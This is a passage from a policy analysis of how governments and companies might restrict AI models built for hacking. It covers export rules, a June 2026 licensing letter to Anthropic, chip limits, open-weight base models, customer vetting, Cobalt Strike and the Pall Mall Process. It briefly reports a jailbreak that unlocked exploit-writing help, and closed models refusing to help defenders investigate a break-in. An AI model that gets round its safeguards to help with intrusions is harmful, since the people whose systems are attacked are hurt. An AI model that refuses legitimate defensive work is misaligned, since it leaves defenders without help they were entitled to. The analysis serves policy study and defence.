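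Model weights posted for everyone count as published, so sending them abroad needs no export licence. A ban on certain uses, like the ban on military use in Deep Hat's licence, probably doesn't change this, because it limits what people do with the model and not whether they pass it on. Screening downloaders might, because a developer who approved each user and forbade redistribution would not have published the weights in the legal sense and could need an export licence. The rule therefore gives developers who want to avoid licensing a reason to drop the checks.

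The exclusion has exceptions, however. Some encryption software remains subject to the regulations after publication, as do files ready to feed into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. Advocates could ask for a similar exception for the weights of powerful hacking models. This would give the government a legal basis for action against an American uploader, but it could not retrieve copies already abroad.

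#### Private delivery

The rules best suit private delivery. When a contractor sends model weights and a harness to a foreign government, that is an export by any definition. The harness can fall under 4D004 even if lawyers disagree about whether the weights do.

The contractor needs a licence to sell to a government in a group D country. ACE can cover a sale to a close ally, but not if the contractor has reason to know that the tool will be used to enter systems without their owners' permission. An intelligence agency that buys an offensive tool usually wants it for that purpose, and the contractor has reason to know this, so even a sale to an ally needs a licence. If the product is military, the State Department's arms-export rules may apply instead, and they take precedence.

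A contractor might claim one of the two exemptions by describing the product as defensive. BIS allows some latitude for teams that test and repair their own networks. But it says that wanting to improve a customer's security is not enough, and that training a foreign body to exploit a flaw in support of offensive operations doesn't qualify. If a US company trains a corporate partner's defenders in a D:1 country and local officials attend, the company may need a licence for what it shows them.

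These exemptions suit bug reports better than AI models. A bug report describes one flaw and goes to the people who can fix it, but a model given to those same people for the same reason can later be used to attack anyone else's systems.

### What the model writes is a separate question

A hosted model can send answers abroad even if the model itself never leaves the country. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that controlled information remains controlled when an AI system produces it, and that the company offering the system is the most plausible exporter. The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. In response to plain questions, every model produced information that would probably need an export licence in at least one weapons category. The testers built nothing from the answers,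 so they did not establish whether the information was accurate.

A US company might need no licence to offer a hacking model to foreign customers, but need one for some of the model's replies. The dual-use rules don't require a licence to export intrusion software itself, which includes finished exploits, so the model can send one to a foreign customer without one. But an explanation of how to develop such exploits may be technology controlled under 4E001.c, and a new command-and-control program may be software controlled under 4D004.

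The company could not safely treat an answer as published just because anyone can open an account. Just Security points out that an answer written for one user has not gone to the public, and that a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published. The company would also need to know where the user is and whether the user works for a government, and users can lie about both. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a successful jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. With open weights, the user runs the model alone, and the argument for treating the developer as the exporter of each answer is much weaker. The article does not address that case.

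### Why advocates want to use these rules

Licensing can cover sales that fall under the AI Act's national security exemption, because export officials routinely examine sales to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The licence requirement applies to companies of any size. Officials can also refuse a licence for a private delivery while the contractor still has the only copy of the model.

A licence can also come with conditions. BIS has authority to check foreign customers before it issues one and to verify after delivery how they use the item, though an intelligence agency is unlikely to welcome inspectors. Requiring software keys that expire may be more practical. The Entity List names foreign parties to which exports need a licence, which the government usually refuses. If the government later added the customer to that list, the contractor would need a licence to renew the key. Without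 renewal, a harness that depends on the key would stop working, but a customer who had copied the weights and written another harness could still use the model.

Most honest sellers would notice little. ACE already lets them supply private customers in most of the world, and BIS puts the average paperwork for an application at 29.6 minutes. (The estimate doesn't include working out whether a model is "specially designed" for anything.)

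SIPRI's proposals would make that last task easier. Brockmann recommends that governments explain when models and training data meet the "required" and "specially designed" tests, and state which uses of AI should trigger controls. Wassenaar or the EU could also add control-list entries for specific sensitive AI technologies. Brockmann's example is facial recognition, but an entry could describe models trained to exploit computer systems, which would avoid the argument over "generation". That entry would still need a measure of hacking skill, or a definition of purpose, narrow enough not to cover every security scanner.

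Brockmann's other proposal is to widen end-use controls. The usual catch-all controls cover unlisted items meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Brockmann would extend the military controls to other high-risk destinations and customers, where someone might divert a model or use it in grave abuses. For hacking models, this looks like the most useful of the proposals, because an official could stop a dangerous sale without first deciding whether model weights count as software.

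### Invisible exports and a divided membership

Models are usually exported over the internet, so customs officers can't inspect them as they would a physical shipment. SIPRI warns that authorities see far less of such intangible transfers and have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some exporters may not realise that they are exporting. Defence contractors have staff who follow the control lists, but a hobbyist who sends model weights to a friend abroad probably doesn't know that the lists exist.

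The distinction between a tool and the exploit it delivers was doubtful from the start. An early Just Security post questioned whether a security auditor's rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a machine, really differs from the program that installs it. AI agents make the distinction even harder to draw, because the same model may write an exploit, launch it and control the compromised machine within a few minutes.

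Rewriting the entries would require consensus at Wassenaar, so Russia can block a change. The European Commission (2025) blames Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine for difficulties in reaching agreement. The 2025 meeting updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, but its public summary lists no change on AI or intrusion software.

Governments can control hacking models without Russia's agreement. In November 2025 the EU for the first time added items to its dual-use list that the international regimes had not agreed, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. It could list hacking models in the same way, and the United States could write its own entry. But a contractor in a country with no such rule could build on a Chinese open-weight model and sell the result without a US or EU licence. US controls do cover some foreign-made software,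 generally when controlled American software makes up more than a quarter of its value, or more than a tenth for exports to embargoed countries. A published American base model wouldn't count towards that share, because publication takes it outside the rules.

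## The case for restricting the open models underneath

Most of the hacking models described so far, including those of Cosine, depthfirst and bebrws, began as open-weight models from much larger companies. A team of five can post-train a trillion-parameter model but can't build one from scratch. Supporters of restricting base models conclude that governments should focus on the few labs that publish strong ones and the platforms that store and run them.

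The case for restricting open models is strongest where the base model supplies most of the skill. General models nearly matched Cogent's VR-1 in the same harness. If that is typical, the publisher's decision to release the weights mattered most. A large lab also has the staff to test a model before releasing it, but it gets only one chance per model because it can't recall the weights afterwards.

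### What the United States has done

The US government first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It created export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The rule exempted published weights, which *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, according to STR Trade's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This second exemption made sense because withholding a model from foreigners achieves little if they can download a better one, but it also meant that each strong open release would weaken the controls on closed models.

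In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That August Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

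#### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that a specific export now needs a licence. The letter covered any transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, Anthropic's two most capable models, to a foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, so it didn't need 4E091. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, and it switched both models off for everyone.

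A further letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the worldwide shutdown lasted 18 days and ended on 30 June. Woodward and Rogoyski write that international access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Reports pointed to a jailbreak that gave users unrestricted help with finding unknown flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic said, according to Lawfare, that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak and used it to identify a handful of minor flaws that the government already knew about. Outsiders can't check either version because the government published neither a threshold nor a technical finding, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains.

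The directive's legal basis is also in dispute. BIS had not generally treated remote use of American software as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of hosted models never leave the country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if BIS can regulate remote access in this way, the precedent could affect many other cloud services.

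The directive worked because Anthropic was an American company and still held the only copies. An American lab that is about to publish weights is in the same position until it posts them, so a similar directive might delay the release. Whether that would be lawful is unsettled, partly because publishing weights takes them outside the export rules and partly because it is unclear whether weights are speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). The administration has since adopted a wider framework for AI models but had not published it by mid-October, and outsiders don't know which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

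#### Threats against Moonshot and its hosts

A letter of this kind would do little to stop a Chinese lab from publishing. Moonshot announced its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Kratsios accused the company of large-scale covert distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The newsletter writer Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it seemed certain that the administration would list some Chinese companies.

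In September, the law professor Sharma (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the administration was reportedly still weighing listing Moonshot and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter warning against broad restrictions. Congress had enacted limits only on what government bodies buy and use, including an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

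An Entity Listing would restrict what American companies can sell to Moonshot, which might make its next model slower and more expensive to build. It would not stop anyone from downloading Kimi, because the listing covers exports to Moonshot and published weights are outside the export rules. Liability for hosts would affect existing models too, but it would depend on where a model came from rather than how well it hacks. A start-up could avoid it by switching from Kimi to gpt-oss-120b.

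#### The November 2026 limits on computing power

The strongest measure now in force concerns chips. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Those companies could still rent time on chips owned by others. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other places, more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also imposed new licence requirements on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for diversion.

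The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they achieve 40% of that in practice, together they perform

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

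At that rate, training Kimi K2 from scratch, at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would take nearly four months. The large reinforcement-learning run in the earlier example, with 100 billion tokens of attempts, would take one day. The rule can therefore slow the production of new base models, but almost anyone could still specialise an existing one.

Z.ai, another Chinese lab, has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, according to anonymous sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source blamed the delay partly on American labs' better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

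The role of distillation is disputed. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks labs depend on it less and less. Z.ai's difficulties suggest that it still matters to at least one lab. If so, the frontier labs have some control over future open models, since they decide who can collect their models' answers in bulk.

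The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip controls. Any effect the rule has on hacking models is a by-product.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Export of closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Unenforced from May 2025, removed November 2026 |
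| Letter to Anthropic | Foreign access to two hosted models | Issued 12 June 2026, lifted 30 June |
| Limits on government purchasing | Use of some Chinese models by public bodies | Enacted |
| Entity Listing of Moonshot | American sales to Moonshot | Threatened in July 2026, still under discussion in September |
| Liability for hosts | American hosting of Chinese models | Reportedly under discussion in September 2026 |
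| Licences for chips in overseas data centres | Large-scale computing for Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Bill extending export controls to remote access | Use of American technology through the cloud | Passed by the House only, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* |

### Restraint in China

China's government has more direct power over Chinese publishers than Washington does. By September 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese labs' most advanced models. Uren doubts that it will long tolerate the release of powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing could change its policy if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

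China already requires providers of public AI services to pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before deployment. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 models had been through this process by the end of 2025. Requiring a similar check before developers publish model weights would therefore be a fairly small administrative step, although the existing assessments also cover political content and may not measure hacking skill well.

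Developers can also restrict their models voluntarily. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for a safety review. A lab could instead remove material about cyberattacks from its model's training data.

Such filtering would probably leave much of the skill intact. Writing an exploit draws on programming, knowledge of how operating systems work and the ability to carry out long tasks, and a lab can't remove those without ruining the model for ordinary software work. A post-trainer can also restore some of what the lab removed. Cosine trained on contest write-ups freely available online, and it could presumably do the same with a filtered model. Filtering probably makes a specialised model harder to obtain mainly for people who would otherwise have used the base model unchanged.

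A review before release is useful only if someone acts on the result. On 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot released the weights as planned four days later, and neither government had the authority to delay the release. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their country of origin. Such a rule would still need a means of enforcement when a foreign lab's open model fails, such as barring domestic platforms from hosting the weights.

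### What governments can still control after publication

Developers lose control of model weights when they publish them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For hacking models, the useful chokepoints are the things people need besides the weights.

Hardware limits who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3 would need about 1.7 terabytes if stored the same way as Cosine's model, and a model has to fit in the combined memory of the chips that run it. Most small companies and criminals would have to rent hardware with that much memory. The hosting provider can ask who they are, look for signs of attacks and close the account, even though it didn't make the model. These checks don't cover WhiteRabbitNeo's seven-billion-parameter model, because it runs on a laptop.

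Licences are a weaker way to control hosts. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot seems to have added the clause to make money, but it could use the same agreement to require logging or customer checks. The clause does not apply to small hosts, and criminal hosts would ignore it.

Repositories such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, are the other obvious candidates for a legal duty. A law could require them to hold back a new model until someone has tested it, to identify the people downloading high-risk models, or to remove models after a warning. The reported executive order leaves open whether "hosting" means storing a file, running the model or both. This matters because a service that runs a model has access to users' requests, while a repository usually has only a record of downloads.

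Models are hard to remove, as the renamed copy of Deep Hat on Featherless suggests. A repository can recognise an exact copy by computing a fingerprint of the file, but a slight change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. To catch altered copies, the repository would have to compare the weights themselves or test how suspicious uploads behave. Identifying every downloader would destroy the core of open access and still do little about misuse by people inside the country, according to a blog post on Just Security.

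### Whom withholding delays

Even a temporary restriction might be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to fix flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when it does. In the model, a lab already has a dangerous but useful AI system and must decide whether to publish it. If the lab withholds it, other people try to get a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or waiting for a competitor's release.

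Each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that the group finds one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publication raises that chance to 100% at once, so it adds e^(−λt). The rates for the first two groups below are Commey's illustrative assumptions, which nobody has measured.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Has a substitute after a year | Added by publication |
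|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. This is plausible, because a spy agency can steal or buy what a volunteer maintaining free software cannot. But publication helps opportunistic attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get the capability. The harm they do might outweigh everything defenders gain, so the lab may still be right to withhold the model. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and each is best under some assumptions.

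One of the policies gives selected defenders the model first and publishes it later. The head start is useful only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and publication comes after τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and attackers search at Commey's rate of 0.95. A six-month window then gives a 52% chance of success. An 11-day window, the gap between Kimi K3's announcement and the release of its weights, gives about 6%. A short delay for a safety review may catch a dangerous model but gives defenders hardly any time to patch.

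The model also shows why restrictions have to target new capabilities. Withholding another AI model does not delay an attacker who has already downloaded an adequate substitute. Entry 4E091 followed the same reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. But a hacking model's maker will usually want the strongest available base, and a restriction could delay the release of a stronger one.

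### The three test cases

A restriction on new base models would limit future hosted products more than current ones. Cosine already has Kimi K2.6 and can keep selling access to ArgusRed. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, Cosine would have to improve an ageing base model or find another supplier, while competitors with access to closed models moved ahead. A duty on hosts would affect Cosine immediately, because it runs the model itself. That duty would need to depend on what the model can do, or Cosine could escape it by switching to a base model from another country.

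Supporters of this approach most want to solve the problem of published weights, and they could partly solve it. A repository could test or refuse to host a strong new base model and the hacking versions made from it. But bebrws needed only a small base model and a single chip. Other people already have copies of that base model, and someone who can't upload a hacking version to a large repository can share it through a smaller one.

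Restrictions on open models would leave private delivery largely unaffected. A contractor can keep copies of every strong open model published so far, post-train one on rented chips while staying well below the November limit, and install it on its customer's servers without using a repository or outside host. A contractor that serves governments can also afford to look for other routes to a strong base, including a private deal with a lab, which puts it among Commey's sophisticated actors. Restricting publication could even help such a contractor by making its private product harder for others to match.

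### Copies, competitors and commercial motives

Restrictions on new base models don't affect the copies people already hold, so the value of the restrictions depends on how quickly those copies become obsolete. If defenders fix the flaws that today's models can find, those models will gradually become less dangerous, though organisations that rarely update their software will remain exposed.

Another objection is that restrictions in one country move users to another country's models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the Fable shutdown began and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this and two other launches as responses to American policy. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the shutdown can have affected only the release's timing and marketing. Their usage figures are more persuasive. On OpenRouter, a service that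 directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before the shutdown, but it means an American ban on publishing would leave users with plenty of alternatives.

Displacement would matter less if the United States and China both restricted their strongest models. Both are considering it, Washington out of concern for its companies' technology and Beijing perhaps out of concern about attacks at home. If both did so, the supply of strong open models would shrink even without an agreement between them. Labs elsewhere could fill part of the gap, though few have enough computing power to do so quickly.

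Critics also suspect the motives of some supporters of restrictions. Free models take business from the American labs, and Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who claims that the labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. This commercial interest doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it is a good reason to base restrictions on published tests of hacking skill. Restrictions would also deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in when closed models refused to help.

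Publishers have commercial motives too. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business, and Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3, according to Sharma. A lab that earns money this way will resist a permanent ban, but it might accept a few months' delay while it sells hosted access and others test the model. Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that being open was necessary "right now" to get people to use its models. Once a lab has enough customers, it may stop publishing its best models for reasons unrelated to hacking.

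## The case for vetting customers

A contractor that already has a copy of Kimi can ignore later restrictions on open models, but it still has to find a buyer. Supporters of customer vetting want sellers of hacking capability to learn who each buyer is, what the buyer will do with the product and against whom, and to refuse the sale if the answers are unacceptable. Banks already do something similar to catch money launderers. Vetting also doesn't require measuring the model's skill or deciding whether weights count as software, problems that complicate AI safety law and export licensing.

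### What a seller can check

Suppose a four-person penetration-testing firm asks for access to a hosted hacking model. The firm says a regional hospital has hired it to attack the hospital's website.

The seller can start by checking identity, comparing a passport with live video of the applicant and looking the firm up in a company register. These checks catch invented people and firms, but not a criminal with a real passport and a clean record.

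The seller then asks about beneficial ownership, meaning which people ultimately own or control the firm. If the register names only a holding company, the seller can ask for documents tracing the ownership up to named individuals. Someone who holds shares on another person's behalf can still hide the real owner. That would also defeat sanctions screening, in which the seller compares the owners' names with government lists. US Treasury sanctions extend to any company in which sanctioned parties' combined stake is at least half, but the seller can't add up stakes it doesn't know about. Even when the owners are known, screening won't catch most criminal hackers, because they aren't on any list.

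Next, the firm states that it plans a two-week test of one website. The firm could easily lie, but the seller can compare the statement with later use and has a reason to end the contract if the two don't match.

The hardest step is verifying that the firm has authority to test the target. The seller can ask the firm to place a code on the hospital's website, but this only proves control of the site, which an intruder could also have. The seller would do better to get a signed letter from the hospital listing the systems and dates, and to confirm it by calling the hospital on a number found independently. That should catch most forgeries, though not a dishonest employee at the hospital. The hospital also can't give permission to attack a cloud company that stores its records.

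None of this helps when the target is software that anyone can download. Researchers and criminals alike can look for flaws in a private copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, without anyone's permission. Any resulting exploit may work on many other people's machines. For this kind of work, the seller can only vet the customer and perhaps require them to report new flaws to the software's maintainers.

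Once the firm has access, the seller can log its requests and the addresses it attacks. The seller can use the logs to detect an attack on a system outside the agreed list, and a well-built harness can block it. The logs won't show what the firm does with an exploit after copying it elsewhere. They also amount to a list of the hospital's unrepaired flaws, so a small seller has to protect them well.

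The seller should repeat the earlier checks periodically, because firms change hands and governments add names to sanctions lists. An annual check would miss an account the firm sold the day after it passed, so the seller also has to watch for sudden changes in how a customer works. If something looks wrong, the seller can cut the customer off, which ends further use of a hosted model but does not recover anything the customer has already taken.

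### How the frontier labs do it

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By April it planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

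In August OpenAI divided access through its Daybreak programme into two tiers. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the controls: identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. The key makes an account harder to steal, but the owner can still let someone else use the account.

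| Programme | Who gets in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing defensive work | General models without the separate filters that screen hacking requests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Those whose authorised work includes exploits or simulated attacks | Models trained for hacking |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
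| Google, Fairwind | Vetted defenders | Gemini 4 Argon without its hacking safeguards |

OpenAI tested how often its models would answer advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or chain several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, answered 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with access to the Daybreak Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through the Daybreak Red tier, answered 95.0%. The models differed much less in skill, and the general model did better on one hard exploit-writing test under the standard limits. Vetting for Daybreak Red therefore mostly controls who gets a model that will answer such requests.

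The latest model in the Red tier makes mistakes in vetting more dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, at first to a selected group of Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training is useful if the model would otherwise access the wrong server, but it does not prevent a dishonest customer from setting a false scope.

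Anthropic has been more selective. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in April 2026 and announced about 150 more in June, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. By then, the first group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Partners seem to have a good deal of freedom once they have access. *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, describes classifiers that monitor these partners for misuse but do not block their requests.

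OpenAI initially kept more blocks in place. Its May 2026 rules barred even verified users from getting help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. To enforce the last of these, OpenAI has to know who has permission, so it faces the same difficulty as Cosine.

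### What specialised makers do

The specialised makers say much less about who they turn away. Cosine can question customers on a booked call, but dk189 was still looking for a good way to restrict access. Cogent stresses the controls around its model instead. MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity?* similarly advertises a product that limits its targets, proves each flaw with a working exploit and supplies the fix. It also points out that attackers "are not waiting on a trusted-access program".

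Limits on targets reduce accidents and make a customer's lies easier to spot later. But even if a system attacks only the listed addresses, someone still has to check who owns them. MindFort's argument about attackers better supports admitting honest defenders quickly than skipping the checks.

### Should suppliers of training environments vet too?

A company that sells training environments could also vet buyers before a hacking model exists. In May 2026 the security company Bugcrowd began selling reinforcement learning environments in which a model looks for flaws in real open-source software, triggers them, judges whether they are exploitable and writes fixes, with automatic scoring at each step. Bugcrowd offers hundreds of thousands of these environments, and AI companies were already using them at launch. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train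 AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions no checks on buyers.

Bugcrowd could vet its customers fairly easily. It is aiming at frontier labs, so it probably has few customers and negotiates with each of them. It could ask who will hold the finished weights, whether the buyer plans to publish them and how the buyer will vet its own customers. A lab's answers will mostly be reassuring, but the answers matter more if the buyer is an unknown start-up or a government contractor.

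A refused buyer would still have other options. depthfirst built its own practice environments, and Cosine used public contest write-ups. Bugcrowd says its product compresses years of engineering work into a few weeks. If that is true, a refusal would delay a buyer with engineers but no other supplier by roughly those years, which is a substantial delay in this field. But the raw material is public code, so competitors can build similar environments, and vetting by Bugcrowd alone would lose much of its value once one of them sold without vetting.

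### Cobalt Strike

The history of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool, shows the risk of relying on vetted sales. Security teams use it to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. A small program on each compromised machine reports to a server, from which the tester sends commands. The tool dates from 2012, and the software company Fortra has owned it since 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

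Fortra vets its buyers, but criminals obtained older versions of its software with the licence checks removed, often from illegal marketplaces. In 2021 attackers used one of these cracked copies against Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft, they had hijacked more than 80% of its computer system by the time they demanded a ransom, and an organisation of over 100,000 people had to go offline. TechTarget reports that Microsoft also linked the ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

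In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC obtained a court order that let them seize internet domains criminals were using with Cobalt Strike, according to SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). Health organisations share information about threats through Health-ISAC. The case rested partly on copyright, because the criminals were running altered copies of the companies' code.

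Police followed in late June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, the result of a three-year investigation. Britain's National Crime Agency led it, with support from forces in six other countries. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* says the operation flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them went offline. By March 2025, Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domains. On average, malicious servers were taken down less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks after detection worldwide. Over two years, the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had dropped by 80%.

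That figure is Fortra's own and counts only observed copies. Better hiding would also produce a drop, and some criminals will have moved to other tools. Even so, the campaign seems to have made cracked copies less useful. It began more than a decade after the tool came out and required Microsoft, a large industry body and the police of seven countries.

A similar campaign against a stolen hacking model would probably be harder. A Cobalt Strike server has to accept connections from the machines it controls, so investigators can scan the internet for it, but a model can run on a computer that accepts no outside connections. Copyright would also be less useful, because it is unclear whether it protects weights, and developers like bebrws let anyone copy theirs. Criminals who shared one hosted copy would be easier to stop, a point SANS's editor made about shared attack platforms in 2023.

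### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France have been trying to make vetting an international norm. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process, which deals with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The term covers spyware, software vulnerabilities, hackers for hire and related technologies (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*). A model sold for breaking into systems seems to fit. At the launch, states, companies and civil society groups signed a non-binding declaration based on accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Large technology and security companies attended, but the businesses whose products had been linked to abuses did not.

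A voluntary code of practice for states followed in April 2025. It had 21 signatories at first, according to CyberScoop's *Voluntary 'Pall Mall Process' seeks to curb spyware abuses*, and 27 countries have now signed. The code has no enforcement mechanism. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that governments were unlikely to accept one because many consider these tools important to national security.

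The organisers then consulted the industry, including exploit developers, and received 68 responses, 27 of them from private companies. Respondents described customer vetting and openness about beneficial ownership as central to good practice. Companies applied both unevenly, depending on their size, maturity and commitment.

On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, endorsed guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance intrusion tools. Under the guidelines, these companies should vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but they face no penalties if they don't. Representatives of 43 countries had attended the conference (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). As of July, Israel and India,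 where several sellers are based, had stayed out of the process, as had Spain.

The human rights group Access Now had wanted more, including mandatory technical kill switches, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, objects to the whole approach, arguing it encourages and normalises the use of spyware.

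Martin expects pressure on companies to come from governments that buy the tools and license their export. This could influence a spyware company that depends on government contracts, but it would have little effect on a start-up like Cosine that is looking for smaller private customers. AI was a main topic at the November meeting, so later guidance may address such start-ups more directly.

### The three test cases

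A hosted service can carry out every step of the vetting process, though labour is the main obstacle. A team of five can't phone the owner of every target, but it can reserve that check for live attacks and let customers scan their own code with less scrutiny.

When a model's weights are published, there may be no seller to vet customers. A repository could question downloaders, but anyone who passed could upload the file elsewhere. The remaining option is for companies that rent out hardware for the largest models to put their customers through most of the same steps.

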